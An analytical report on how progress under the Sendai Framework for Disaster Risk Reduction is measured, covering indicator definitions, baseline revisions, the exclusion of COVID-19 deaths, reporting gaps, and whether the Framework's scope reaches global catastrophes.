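The UN's general definition of **directly affected people** includes people who were evacuated or displaced. The indicator is narrower, and officials calculate it by adding up four groups: people who were injured or ill, people whose homes were damaged, people whose homes were destroyed, and people whose livelihoods were disrupted or destroyed. A home counts as damaged if it needs minor repairs but may still be habitable, and as destroyed if people can no longer live in it or must rebuild it.

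People do not count toward target B just because they were evacuated, partly because many of them already appear in the housing figures. This rule also helps by preventing a town that evacuated everyone in time from looking worse than a town that evacuated nobody.

The four groups can still overlap. Take a family of five whose house collapses, leaving one member injured and two without farm work. They add five to the housing figure, one to the injured and two to livelihoods, so they count as eight affected people unless officials remove the duplicates.

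**Direct economic loss** is the monetary value of physical assets that the disaster has wholly or partly destroyed, such as homes, schools, power lines, factories and crops. The working group describes it as nearly equivalent to physical damage. Indirect loss is the resulting fall in economic output, such as when a factory closes for a month because its supplier is flooded.

Measuring loss in money gives more weight to expensive property. If a mud-brick house in Town A is worth $2,000 and a concrete one in Town B is worth $60,000, the loss of thirty homes in Town A counts the same as the loss of one in Town B. Because losses are divided by global GDP, governments could also report that they had met target C even though losses had risen. If direct losses rose by 20 per cent while the world economy grew by 30 per cent, for example, the ratio would fall by about 8 per cent.

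### How the figures reach the Monitor

Since 2018 governments have reported through the Sendai Framework Monitor, an online system. Under UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Monitor reporting guidance*, each country names a coordinator, who can assign individual targets to contributors in other ministries and agencies. After the flood in Town A, the health ministry might enter the deaths and the housing ministry the destroyed homes. Contributors can validate and approve their own entries.

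Many of the figures for targets A to D come from DesInventar Sendai, a database of individual disasters that UNDRR provides as part of the system. UNDRR asks governments to begin reporting on the previous calendar year by 31 March and to finish by 30 September, though they can enter data at any time. Once a country has validated its data, anyone can view them as charts, maps and tables.

Governments can also correct their data for earlier years, including the baseline years, so the baseline sometimes changes. For 2005–2014, the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives 1,199 affected people per 100,000, while UNDRR's data page gives 1,227.

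All the data are official national figures. An insurer's or a university's estimate cannot replace a government's figure that looks too low, and UNDRR does not estimate figures for countries that fail to report. One reason to use official figures is that national agencies can record many small floods and landslides that most international databases miss, because those databases include only events above a certain size and rely on second-hand sources with inconsistent methods. The drawback is that governments supply the evidence on their own performance. UNDRR takes part in validation, according to its metadata, but it has no power to inspect. Official errors can also make a government look worse, as with the apparent overcount of deaths on Kutubdia in 1991.

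### Calculating the death rate

The formula for target A is short:

Deaths per 100,000 = (deaths + missing people) ÷ population × 100,000

The rate is calculated using the population of the countries covered by the data. If countries with a combined population of 500 million report 4,000 dead and missing in a year, the rate is 0.8 per 100,000 people. Target A uses an average over a longer period, because one year of data gives little information about rare events.

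The UN Statistics Division gives an average of 41,023 disaster deaths a year for 2015–2024 and a rate of 0.75 per 100,000 people. Together, these figures imply a covered population of about 5.5 billion (41,023 ÷ 0.75 × 100,000). The world's population averaged roughly 7.8 billion over those years, so the "global" rate leaves out about three people in ten.

| | 2005–2014 | 2015–2024 |
|---|---|---|
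| Deaths and missing people per year | 88,185 | 41,023 |
| Rate per 100,000 | 2.11 | 0.75 |
| Implied population | 4.2 billion | 5.5 billion |
| Approximate share of the world | 60% | 70% |

The implied populations are approximate and would shift somewhat if UNDRR averaged ten yearly rates instead of dividing total deaths by total population. Dividing by the population of reporting countries is the right choice, because using the whole world's population would count every country that failed to report as having no deaths. That would lower the rate for 2015–2024 to about 0.53.

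The change in coverage between the two periods is harder to deal with. The implied population grew by about 31 per cent, while the world's population grew by about 12 per cent, so the later figure seems to cover more countries, or more years for the same countries. This does not distort the comparison if the additions resemble the rest, but if they are safer places, the average rate falls even though nobody's risk has changed.

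Ten years is also a short time for averaging rare disasters. One more cyclone as deadly as Nargis, which killed 140,000 people, would have raised the yearly average for 2015–2024 to about 55,000 and the rate from 0.75 to about 1.0. The published figures also exclude COVID-19, although the Framework covers epidemics and other biological hazards. Including the pandemic would raise the yearly average to about 640,000, even at the lowest toll that Stauffer and colleagues give, 6 million deaths.

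The published figures also cover different periods from target A, which compares 2005–2015 with 2020–2030. The later period begins in 2015 in the UN Statistics Division's figures and in 2016 on UNDRR's data page, so about half of each falls before 2020. Under the normal timetable, governments will start to report their 2030 losses in early 2031, so nobody can calculate the final result for target A before then.

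### What the indicators miss

Target C leaves out indirect losses because, according to the working group's report, they often appear later, sometimes far from the disaster, and can be difficult to measure. But they can make up most of a disaster's cost. For example, an epidemic can close thousands of businesses without damaging a building, and target C would count almost none of that loss.

The indicators for target D count damaged facilities and service interruptions without regard to size or duration. A village clinic with a broken roof and a collapsed city hospital each add one to the number of damaged or destroyed health facilities. The number of disruptions to schooling does not show whether schools closed for a day or a year.

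A larger gap is that none of the 38 indicators measures the level of risk, even though the Framework aims to reduce risk as well as losses. If Town B lets more people settle on its flood plain, the figures for targets A to D stay the same until the river floods.

The global indicator closest to a measure of risk is G-5, the number of countries where people have access to usable information about disaster risk. It tracks whether risk assessments are available, not what they contain. Governments can add national targets to the Monitor, which UNDRR intends to cover reductions in risk and gains in resilience, but each country chooses its own, so they do not produce a global figure. An agreed measure of risk would have required every government to model its hazards, exposure and vulnerability in a comparable way. The working group probably could not have achieved this, since it could not even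 make a breakdown of data by sex and age compulsory.

Target G has a similar weakness. Indicator G-3 is the number of people per 100,000 covered by early warning information through local governments or national channels, but people counted as covered may not receive a warning. Bangladesh had a national warning system when Cyclone Sidr struck, but nobody warned the residents of Char Khali.

Target E, as governments worded it, also does not distinguish a good strategy from a poor one. Its first indicator is the number of countries that "adopt and implement" a national strategy in line with the Framework. A plan without a budget or deadlines can add one to the total, just as a plan with both does. The Monitor includes criteria for scoring a strategy, and UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, lists a percentage score for adoption and implementation alongside the count of countries. But governments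 supply these scores themselves, and a country can raise the total for target E without a high score.

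## What the monitoring record shows

Governments have now entered enough data in the Sendai Framework Monitor to compare the years before and after they adopted the Framework. By October 2025, 176 countries had reported on the targets, though only 87 had reported on all seven. UNDRR's summary of April 2026 gives these results:

| Target | Starting point | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| A: deaths and missing people per 100,000 a year, without COVID-19 | 2.12 (2005–2014) | 0.75 (2016–2025) |
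| B: affected people per 100,000 a year, without COVID-19 | 1,227 (2005–2014) | 2,449 (2016–2025) |
| C: direct economic loss | None given | More than $1 trillion, or over 0.3% of reporting countries' GDP (2016–2025) |
| D: damaged or destroyed facilities | None given | 92,947, probably a year (2016–2025) |
| E: countries with a national strategy | 56 (2015) | 151 (2026) |
| F: reported financial flows | None given | Less than $1 billion (2025) |
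| G: countries with a multi-hazard early warning system | 55 (2015) | 128 (2026) |

UNDRR's figure for target D cannot be a total for the decade, although UNDRR presents it as one. On the same page, UNDRR reports 37,493 facilities a year for the least developed countries alone, or about 375,000 over ten years, which is more than the stated total.

IRDR's *Accelerating the Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction* (2026), a draft from an international research programme, finds the clearest improvement on targets A, E and G, and little or none on B, C, D and F. Target A is the only one of the three most improved targets that concerns losses, so the claim that people have become safer depends heavily on the fall in deaths.

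### How far deaths have fallen

UNDRR reports that the death rate has fallen by 65 per cent. A year earlier, the UN reported a fall of about 50 per cent. Most of the difference comes from a new baseline.

| Published | Baseline rate | Baseline deaths a year | Later rate | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1.77 | Not given | 0.84 (2012–2021) | 53% |
| April 2023 | 1.64 | Not given | 0.86 (2012–2021) | 48% |
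| April 2024 | 1.62 | 65,183 | 0.82 (2013–2022) | 49% |
| April 2025 | 1.61 | 65,597 | 0.79 (2014–2023) | 51% |
| April 2026 | 2.11 | 88,185 | 0.75 (2015–2024) | 64% |

The figures for January 2023 come from the United Nations' *Main findings and recommendations of the midterm review* (2023). The other figures come from an annual series that includes the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2023* (2023) and the editions for 2024, 2025 and 2026. The baseline covers 2005–2014, except in April 2023, when it ran to 2015. If the UN had kept the baseline of 1.61, the fall to 0.75 would be 53 per cent.

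Between April 2025 and April 2026 the baseline rose by 22,588 deaths a year, or about 226,000 over the decade. UNDRR supplied the figures for both reports and explained the change in neither. One possibility is that a government reported a very deadly disaster from those years for the first time. Four disasters stand out in the decade, with these commonly cited tolls:

- Kashmir earthquake, 2005: about 73,000
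- Cyclone Nargis, 2008: about 140,000
- Sichuan earthquake, 2008: about 87,000, including the missing
- Haiti earthquake, 2010: about 223,000, an early government figure (some later estimates are below 100,000)

Together the four disasters account for about 523,000 deaths. The old baseline amounted to 656,000 deaths over the decade. If it had included all four at these tolls, all other disasters combined would have killed only about 13,000 people a year. That is implausibly low compared with the 41,000 deaths a year that governments reported for the following decade, so at least one of the four was probably missing from the baseline or heavily undercounted.

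Haiti is the most likely source of the 226,000 added deaths, a number close to its government's early figure. Small island states also make up 0.5 per cent of the population in the 2026 data, up from 0.3 per cent in UNDRR's *Monitoring the Sendai Framework* (2024). The increase is roughly 11 million people, which is about the population of Haiti, but also of Cuba or the Dominican Republic, so naming Haiti remains a guess.

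If the guess is right, the new baseline is more complete than the old one and the UN was right to adopt it. But the baseline would also depend even more on the four disasters, which would account for 59 per cent of its deaths. Without them, the average would drop from 88,185 deaths a year to about 36,000, and the rate from 2.11 to about 0.86.

A fair comparison should also leave out the worst disaster of the later decade, the February 2023 earthquake in Türkiye and Syria, which killed nearly 60,000 people. Assuming the Monitor includes the full toll, leaving it out lowers the later rate from 0.75 to about 0.64, and the fall between the decades becomes about 25 per cent instead of 64 per cent.

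This calculation has its own bias. If better warnings prevented another death toll like that of Nargis after 2014, leaving Nargis out of the baseline hides that success. This applies less to the other three disasters, which were earthquakes. Stronger buildings save lives in earthquakes, but replacing weak ones takes decades, and no policy affects whether a major earthquake strikes near a large city in a given decade.

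The recorded tolls are uncertain as well. *Challenges with Disaster Mortality Data and Measuring Progress* warns that disaster deaths remain difficult to quantify accurately. In January 2023 the UN gave an average of 42,833 deaths a year for 2015–2021, but that April it gave 47,337 for the same period.

Disaster deaths have probably fallen relative to population, since the rate is lower even when the largest disasters are excluded. The size of the fall is much less certain, and "about two-thirds" is the largest of several defensible estimates.

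### Why COVID-19 is missing

All the death rates above exclude COVID-19, the deadliest disaster of the period, although UNDRR originally wanted governments to report deaths from it. The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNDRR worked on a guide to entering COVID-19 deaths, cases and disruptions to health services in the Monitor, and trained more than 150 people to use it.

The UN at first counted COVID-19 deaths as disaster deaths. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2022* gave a total of 297,540 disaster deaths for 2020, as reported by 80 countries. COVID-19 caused at least 80 per cent of these deaths, and the total exceeded the 286,000 that governments had reported for the previous five years combined. The report concluded that the pandemic had reversed progress and placed the goal of reducing mortality "beyond reach".

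In its midterm review of January 2023, the United Nations excluded COVID-19 from the main mortality rate but listed the deaths beside it, with 37 countries reporting 599,239 for 2020 and 237,518 for 2021. It wrote that the pandemic had offset the improvement. By April 2023, the emphasis had shifted to the fall in other deaths, which the UN Statistics Division's report for that year argued "deserves recognition", though it still discussed the pandemic at some length. The division's 2026 report mentions only in brackets that the rate excludes COVID-19.

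Excluding COVID-19 deaths greatly changes the result. The 37 countries reported 836,757 of these deaths over the two years, an average of 83,676 a year over a decade.

| | Deaths a year | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2014 | 88,185 | 2.11 |
| 2015–2024, without COVID-19 | 41,023 | 0.75 |
| 2015–2024, with reported COVID-19 deaths | 124,699 | about 2.28 |

Adding the deaths triples the yearly average, turning a 64 per cent fall from the baseline into a rise of about 8 per cent.

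The death count in the Sendai Framework Monitor is far too low because most countries entered no COVID-19 deaths. The midterm review cites WHO figures of 1.9 million deaths in 2020 and 3.5 million in 2021, of which the Monitor had recorded about 15 per cent. By April 2023 governments had raised their total to about 1 million, including 414,318 for 2021.

The pandemic matters even more for the comparison that governments agreed on, between 2005–2015 and 2020–2030, because its worst years fall at the start of the later period. Spread over those eleven years, the 836,757 deaths come to about 76,000 a year. If other disasters continue to kill about 41,000 people a year, the rate would be about 2.1, the same as the baseline. The decision to exclude COVID-19 could therefore determine whether governments meet target A.

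UNDRR doesn't explain the exclusion on its data page, and neither does the UN in its annual reports. The closest thing to an explanation is in an older version of the UN's notes on the indicator, kept on the website of the Palestinian statistics office (PCBS). The notes describe large catastrophes as outliers and recommend that countries report losses event by event, so that analysts can study trends in which such events "can be included or excluded". UNDRR's December 2024 version still warns that large catastrophes greatly influence the totals, but omits that phrase.

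Excluding COVID-19, the largest disaster, from the later period makes the trend look better than it was, because UNDRR leaves outliers such as Cyclone Nargis and the Haiti earthquake in the baseline. There are decent arguments for a separate COVID-19 figure, though the same reasoning applies to those earlier disasters. With so few countries reporting, a combined rate would partly reflect which governments submitted data, and it would hide any progress against floods and storms. UNDRR could avoid the problem by publishing the rate with and without COVID-19, as it came close to doing in the midterm review.

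### More people affected, or better records

The rate of people affected by disasters has doubled since the baseline decade. The UN Statistics Division attributes the increase to growing exposure and vulnerability, which it links to urbanisation, environmental damage and climate change.

Better records probably explain part of the rise in people affected. In its 2024 report, the Division gave an average of 29 million affected people a year for 2005–2014 and 133 million for 2015–2022. The number more than quadrupled, while the rate rose by only 69 per cent. The rate adjusts for the size of the population in the data, so much of the growth in the number must come from wider coverage. The rate can also rise when a country that recorded only its worst floods starts recording small ones too. Officials are more likely to overlook a damaged house than a death, so better recording would affect target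 B more than target A.

The trend also depends on how one groups the years. According to the 2024 report, the yearly rate fell from 4,086 per 100,000 in 2015 to 619 in 2022, a drop of 85 per cent that the report called a "decisive downward trend". Over the same period, the ten-year average was rising. UNDRR's latest average, for 2016–2025, is still 2,449 even though it no longer includes the peak year of 2015. Either many more people were affected after 2022 or governments have since raised their figures for earlier years.

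The midterm review reported that the number of affected people rose from 1,147 to 2,066 per 100,000, an increase of 80 per cent. At a UN meeting in May 2023, the president of the General Assembly, Csaba Kőrösi, said that the known number of affected people had "jumped 80-fold since 2015", according to PINA's *Weak and insufficient progress made towards disaster risk reduction* (2023). He probably misread the percentage.

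### Economic loss and infrastructure

UNDRR's total of more than $1 trillion in disaster losses for 2016–2025 averages a little over $100 billion a year. The 2023 midterm review put losses for 2015–2021 at more than $330 billion a year, or about 1 per cent of reporting countries' GDP, and described even that as a serious underestimate. Losses at that rate would total $2.3 trillion over the seven years, but in October 2024 UNDRR gave a total of about $1.1 trillion for 2015–2023. Since the longer period includes the shorter one, the estimate for 2015–2021 must have fallen by more than half.

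allAfrica's *Indirect Disaster Effects Cost the World Nearly $2 Trillion Per Year* (2025) cites a UNDRR report that puts average disaster costs this century at $180–200 billion a year, nearly twice the Monitor's figure. The gap could exist because the Monitor's data omit some countries and disasters. The article also reports the Secretary-General's estimate of nearly $2 trillion a year for indirect effects, which target C does not count.

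Direct losses were about 0.3 per cent of GDP in both the 2024 and 2026 summaries. This suggests that losses are stable at best relative to GDP, but target C has no baseline and the figures have been heavily revised, so it is not possible to say with confidence whether losses are falling.

The infrastructure figures have the same weakness. The midterm review reported an average of 142,852 damaged or destroyed facilities a year for 2015–2021, and UNDRR's 2024 summary reported 92,199 a year for 2015–2023. These averages imply that the total fell from about 1 million to 830,000 even though the second period includes the first and is two years longer, so the lower average again probably reflects corrected data rather than an improvement.

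### Strategies and warning systems

The number of countries with national strategies more than doubled from 55 in 2015 to 123 in 2020, the deadline for target E, according to the UN Statistics Division's 2022 report. Governments can therefore reasonably claim to have met the target on time. The number has since reached 151, and 121 countries also report local strategies. In those countries, an average of 72 per cent of local governments have one.

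The quality of the strategies is harder to judge. By the end of 2021, 61 countries rated theirs as substantially or comprehensively in line with the Framework, up from 15 in 2015 but still only half of the countries with a strategy. In 2023 governments gave themselves an average score of 0.67 out of 1 for carrying out their national strategies.

Warning systems have spread at a similar pace. In October 2024, 113 countries reported having one, of which 69 rated it "limited to moderate" and 44 "substantial to comprehensive". By 2026, 128 countries reported having one and only 62 gave the lower rating, so the other 66 presumably gave a higher one. If the ratings are accurate, existing systems improved while countries were setting up new ones.

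Coverage by multi-hazard early warning systems is still limited in the least developed countries, where people need it most. Of these 44 countries, 26 had a system in October 2025. Their average coverage score was 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.54 for all countries with a system.

### The midterm review and funding

In the midterm review, the United Nations concluded that countries were not on track to achieve the Framework's outcome and goal by 2030. The review drew on national reviews by 75 governments and on contributions from UN bodies and outside groups.

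The findings were most positive about information. Of the governments that held consultations, 93 per cent reported better risk information and management, and 110 countries were using the DesInventar database to record losses. But fewer than half of the countries that reported on the targets said they had accessible, usable risk information. They also knew more about natural hazards than about human-made ones.

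Countries had written strategies faster than they had changed the institutions that would carry them out. The review found "minimal evidence of improvement" in coordination, and disaster agencies still worked separately from those responsible for climate and development. Most countries recognised that they needed to update their laws, but progress was largely confined to rich ones. Many of the poorest countries and small island states said that local governments and communities were almost completely absent from planning.

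Governments responded in May 2023 with a political declaration calling for better ways of sharing disaster data, among other things. A year later, the United Nations' *Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* (2024) still found that "risk creation is outpacing reduction efforts". UNDRR's *Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015-2030* (2025), a summary of the Secretary-General's next report, again lists inadequate financing and data gaps among the main problems.

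The share of international development aid spent on reducing risk before disasters has barely changed. It was 0.4 per cent from 1990 to 2010 and 0.5 per cent from 2010 to 2019, and in 2024 the UN again put it at 0.5 per cent. The UN also estimated in 2024 that governments spend less than 1 per cent of their own budgets on prevention. Of the aid given for disasters in 2018 and 2019, only about 4 per cent went to prevention and preparedness.

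The Target F data are a poor guide to the trend in support. Countries reported receiving $3.5 billion in aid for disaster risk reduction in 2022 and about $1 billion in 2023, and UNDRR gives less than $1 billion for 2025. This could reflect a steep decline in aid or a few missing reports, since only 42 developing countries had reported receiving any such aid over the decade before the midterm review. The counts of training and similar support are even less reliable. They rose from 2,203 "examples" in the midterm review to more than 34,000 "instances" in the 2024 report, which added only three years of data.

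UNDRR's annual report for 2025 states that when high-risk, low-income countries invest in reducing disaster risk, the benefits regularly exceed the costs by more than ten to one. If that is true, governments and donors are passing up investments with very high returns. Politics probably explains some of this, since disaster relief is more visible to voters than deaths that were prevented. Poor countries may also be unable to raise the money, even for projects that would later pay for themselves.

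### How much credit the Framework deserves

In the same annual report, UNDRR says its role made the fall in deaths and other gains possible. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025) is more cautious and attributes the fall partly to better infrastructure, early warning and emergency response. The Framework recommends all three, but governments were working on them before 2015, as Bangladesh's experience with cyclones shows.

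The timing also counts against giving the Framework most of the credit. In the midterm review, the average death rate for 2012–2021 had already fallen to 0.84 from a baseline of 1.77, and three of those years came before the Framework existed. Later averages are only slightly lower. Most of the fall appeared once the ten-year average no longer included 2005 to 2011, when all four great disasters occurred.

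Nearly every government adopted the Framework at the same time, so there is no comparison group of similar countries without it. Researchers can still compare countries that carried out its measures thoroughly with those that did not, and UNDRR has done something like this for early warning. It claims that disaster mortality is about six times lower in countries with comprehensive warning systems than in those with limited ones.

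Warnings can save lives, but the sixfold difference does not measure how many they save. Countries with good warning systems also tend to be richer, with stronger houses, better hospitals and more reliable roads. In the UN's 2024 figures, disasters killed 2.05 people per 100,000 a year in the least developed countries and 0.67 in middle-income countries.

A hypothetical example shows how much income could explain. Suppose that warnings have no effect at all, and that disasters kill 0.3 people per 100,000 in rich countries and 2.0 in poor ones. Of the people living under comprehensive warning systems, 90 per cent are in rich countries. Of those living under limited systems, 90 per cent are in poor countries. The death rates would be:

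- Comprehensive systems: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.47
- Limited systems: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.83

Mortality would be nearly four times lower under comprehensive systems, even though the systems had saved nobody. A larger income gap or a sharper division between the groups could make the difference sixfold. Good government could also make the systems look more effective than they are. The UN Statistics Division notes that countries with more advanced disaster risk reduction strategies tend to have more comprehensive warning systems, and a government that manages both probably also enforces its building code.

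Some countries suffer more disasters than others, so deaths can also be compared with the number of people affected. For 2015–2024, the least developed countries recorded about 62 deaths per 100,000 people affected, twice the global figure of about 31. People in these countries are affected more often, and they are also more likely to die when they are. This supports the idea that vulnerability matters a great deal, but it does not separate the effect of warnings from that of housing or medical care.

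A better test would compare deaths from storms of similar strength in countries of similar income, before and after some of those countries improved their warnings. It would need records of how many people were exposed and how many died in each disaster. Few countries have published such records in a comparable form.

There is a stronger case that the Framework improved the records themselves. The number of countries using the Monitor rose from 88 in 2018 to 155 by March 2022, and governments would have been very unlikely to report on the same 38 indicators without an agreement to do so. The UN has since endorsed a common standard for disaster statistics, which Eco-Business' *UN endorses first-ever global statistical framework to measure disaster risk and impacts* describes as aligned with the Framework. The Framework probably also contributed to the spread of national strategies, which governments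 were specifically asked to adopt under target E, though a few may only have renamed an existing plan.

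## Whether the Framework covers global catastrophes

The Sendai Framework might also be a model for reducing the risk of catastrophes far larger than any that governments have recorded under it. The case for using it in this way needs four premises:

1. Global catastrophes fall within the Framework's idea of disaster risk.
2. Governments can assess these risks and measure progress in reducing them.
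3. Reducing exposure and vulnerability lowers the risks.
4. Voluntary coordination led by states can change the behaviour of those who create the risks.

If the second premise is false, governments cannot tell whether their efforts are succeeding. If the third is false, they are working on the wrong thing, and if the fourth is false, the people who run weapons programmes or dangerous laboratories will carry on as before.

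The first premise concerns both the UN's concepts and the Framework's mandate. A global catastrophe might fit the concepts of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity even if governments never agreed to deal with it under the Framework. Governments could then use the concepts in another agreement, but they would have to negotiate it first, and disaster agencies tend to work on what is in their mandate.

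The Framework's concepts fit fairly well. A very large volcanic eruption, for example, can send gases high into the atmosphere, where they form aerosols that reflect sunlight. The surface cools, rainfall decreases and harvests fail, possibly for a decade or more. The aerosols are the hazard, dependence on imported grain is a vulnerability and food stocks are a capacity. Stauffer and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 to 2.9 billion people would lose food intake soon after such an eruption. Exposure fits less well, because the hazard can reach most of the planet.

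### What paragraph 15 includes

Under paragraph 15, the Framework applies to disasters that are small-scale or large-scale, frequent or infrequent, and sudden or slow in onset. They can be caused by natural or man-made hazards, as well as "related environmental, technological and ...". The word "related" is vague, but it probably excludes very little, since every hazard is natural, man-made or both.

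The UN defines a large-scale disaster by its need for outside assistance and sets no upper limit. The category therefore includes both the 2010 Haiti earthquake, when foreign governments could send food, and a worldwide famine, when they might have none to spare. Stauffer and colleagues conclude that neither the definition nor disaster response plans adequately consider global catastrophes.

**Infrequent.** The United Nations vocabulary ties frequency to a hazard's probability and its return period, the average time between events. Stauffer and colleagues put the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more at one in six per century, which implies a return period of about 550 years. A nuclear war between two armed states has never happened, so it has no return period. The lack of precedent does not exclude it, because the UN defines a hazard as something that "may cause" harm.

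The vocabulary describes human-induced hazards as those resulting entirely or mainly from "human activities and choices", which seems to include deliberate acts as well as accidents. Technological hazards can arise from industrial conditions, dangerous procedures, infrastructure failures or "specific human activities". The examples are familiar, such as dam failures, factory explosions and nuclear radiation, but the definition is broad enough to cover technologies that did not exist in 2015.

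**Biological hazards** include disease-causing microorganisms and toxins. The definition does not depend on a pathogen's origin, so it includes viruses made in a laboratory.

The Framework's terms are broad, and paragraph 15 sets no upper limit on the size of a disaster, so the wording covers almost every global catastrophe that researchers discuss. Governments probably had smaller disasters in mind, since most of the Framework's activities concern things like building codes, evacuation drills and local risk maps.

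### Climate change and armed conflict

One limit on the Framework's scope is in a footnote, which leaves climate change issues within the mandate of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty under which governments negotiate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions.

The Framework covers the effects of climate change, and the UN vocabulary gives sea-level rise as an example of a slow-onset disaster. Cutting emissions is covered by the climate treaty. In disaster policy, "mitigation" means lessening the impact of a hazard, for example with stronger buildings, while in climate policy it means reducing emissions.

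The second limit is in a note to the UN's definition of hazard, which the General Assembly endorsed almost two years after the Framework. Under this note, human-induced hazards do not include "the occurrence or risk of armed conflicts", or other situations of social instability or tension that are subject to international humanitarian law (the law of war) and national legislation. Because the note covers the risk of conflict as well as its occurrence, it excludes both work to make a war less likely and the response to one.

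A nuclear attack by one state on another is an armed conflict, so it falls outside the definition. An accidental explosion at a weapons depot in peacetime would probably count as a technological hazard. It is less clear whether the definition covers the effects of a nuclear war on a country that takes no part in it.

After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight around the world and cause a nuclear winter. Stauffer and colleagues cite a study in which up to 5 billion people die of hunger. The nine states with nuclear weapons have fewer than 4 billion inhabitants in total, so if 5 billion people died, more than a billion of the deaths would be in other countries.

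On a narrow reading of the note, this famine is outside the Framework because a war caused it. On a broader reading, the note excludes the war but not its physical effects, since the UN lists cold spells, drought and nuclear radiation as examples of hazards. The broader reading makes more sense. The note appears to leave out armed conflict because other bodies of law deal with it, but the law of war mainly regulates how the parties fight and does not help a neutral country store grain. Under the broader reading, Bangladesh could use the Framework to prepare for failed harvests after a nuclear war, but not to press for fewer warheads.

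The main candidates for a global catastrophe come out as follows:

| Catastrophe | Within the scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | Yes | Pathogens are biological hazards |
| Pandemic from an engineered pathogen | Yes, unless a state releases it in a war | The origin of the pathogen does not matter, but armed conflict is excluded |
| Volcanic winter | Yes | Volcanic emissions are geological hazards |
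| Asteroid impact | Probably | It is a natural hazard, though the UN vocabulary has no category for objects from space |
| Nuclear war | No | It is an armed conflict |
| Famine from nuclear winter in a neutral country | Arguably | The note excludes conflict but does not mention its physical effects |
| Extreme climate change | Effects only | Emissions belong to the climate treaty |
| Accident or misuse involving advanced AI | Probably | It fits the definition of a technological hazard, but no UN text on the scope names it |

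### Which hazards experts think could escalate

A September 2023 briefing by Stauffer and colleagues is the most direct attempt to connect the Framework with global catastrophes. It came from UNDRR, the International Science Council, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Switzerland. The Simon Institute paid for the underlying survey.

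The survey started from the Hazard Information Profiles, a standard list of hazards that UNDRR and the International Science Council maintain. The list then had 302 entries in eight groups, from 88 biological hazards to eight societal ones. Stauffer and colleagues sent the survey to specialists in all eight groups through expert networks linked to UNDRR, and asked which hazards could escalate into a global catastrophic or existential risk, and how. They used 254 of the responses and also held online discussions with experts before and after the survey.

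They selected hazards by the level of agreement among the people who gave an opinion on each one. For international armed conflict, 26 respondents thought it could escalate and none disagreed, so agreement was 100 per cent. For flash floods, 38 thought so and 39 did not, which gave 49 per cent. They left out any hazard with fewer than five responses. These are the ten hazards with the highest agreement, in no order of importance:

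| Group | Hazard | How it could escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Geological | Volcanic gases and aerosols | Less sunlight, a colder climate and failed harvests |
| Biological | Deadly pandemics | Fast spread of a natural or engineered pathogen |
| Biological | Antimicrobial resistance | Treatments stop working and outbreaks become epidemics |
| Biological | Harmful algal blooms | Toxins enter seafood and fish die from lack of oxygen |
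| Technological | Nuclear agents and nuclear winter | Smoke blocks sunlight and causes famine |
| Technological | Radiation agents | Contamination of large areas for long periods |
| Technological | Infrastructure disruption | Failures spread through communications and power networks |
| Technological | Hazards related to the internet of things | Attacks through connected devices reach hospitals, banks and energy supplies |
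| Social | International armed conflict | More states join in, possibly leading to a nuclear exchange |
| Social | Environmental degradation from conflict | Pollution and scarcity feed further instability |

Respondents also named climate change and AI, which were missing from the list's 302 entries. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that they were missing because each combines many hazards or is still emerging. They treat climate change as an amplifier of other hazards. They think AI could also worsen many other hazards, including war and engineered pandemics, as well as being an existential risk in its own right.

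The survey does not match the UN's official definition very well. Stauffer and colleagues report unanimous agreement only for international armed conflict, which is the one hazard the definition expressly excludes.

### Problems with the survey

The inclusion of harmful algal blooms is surprising. These growths of algae can poison seafood, remove oxygen from the water, ruin fish farms and make people seriously ill. But Stauffer and colleagues do not explain how the blooms could kill close to 10 per cent of humanity, and write only that they could become "a major environmental crisis".

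Antimicrobial resistance is a more plausible choice, but its present death toll is also too low. Bacterial resistance was associated with about 4.95 million deaths in 2019. At that rate, the deaths would take about 160 years to reach 10 per cent of humanity. Resistance could contribute to a global catastrophe by leaving doctors without a treatment for a new epidemic, but the hazard would then be the epidemic, with resistance closer to a vulnerability.

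An asteroid impact is not among the ten, although Stauffer and colleagues use it as their example of an event that could directly cause human extinction. The 302 entries included both meteorite impacts and near-Earth objects. Perhaps too few specialists answered the question, or perhaps they thought an asteroid would strike but not "escalate".

The selection rule could explain some of these results. Suppose 80 per cent of relevant experts believe a hazard could escalate. If five of them answer, there is a 33 per cent chance that all five say yes and the hazard scores 100 per cent. If 26 answer, the chance of that score is 0.3 per cent. A rule based on percentages therefore favours hazards that few people assessed. Stauffer and colleagues give the number of answers for armed conflict and flash floods but not for algal blooms, so it is unclear whether this happened.

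Nearly half of the 77 people who assessed flash floods thought such floods could escalate to a global catastrophe, though it is hard to imagine one killing hundreds of millions of people, even indirectly. Many respondents probably took "escalate" to mean that a local disaster can have serious effects further away, which is true of many hazards. If they applied the same meaning to algal blooms, the high agreement on those is less puzzling.

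Some of the ten names also do not match the original list. That list had no general entry for deadly pandemics, for example, only separate ones for pandemic influenza, COVID-19, Ebola and other diseases. The entry for nuclear agents did not mention nuclear winter. Stauffer and colleagues must have combined or renamed some entries, but they do not explain how they then calculated the level of agreement.

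They acknowledge that the list is not exhaustive and note that it agrees with the academic literature. That is true of pandemics, volcanic eruptions and nuclear war, which have a substantial literature on how they could kill a large share of humanity. For the other entries, the survey shows mainly that disaster specialists are willing to consider them global risks. It does not show how likely or deadly they are, because it included no questions about either.

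### Ten shared characteristics and the problems they cause

Stauffer and colleagues use the list, together with the literature, to identify ten characteristics that dangerous hazards tend to share. They reason that nobody can predict every new hazard, but if new hazards resemble known ones, governments can prepare for the shared characteristics instead. They match each characteristic with a weakness in how governments manage risk, and illustrate the weakness with a past event.

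| Characteristic of the hazard | Weakness in governance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grows exponentially and spreads by itself | Inadequate preparedness | Ebola in West Africa, 2014–2016 |
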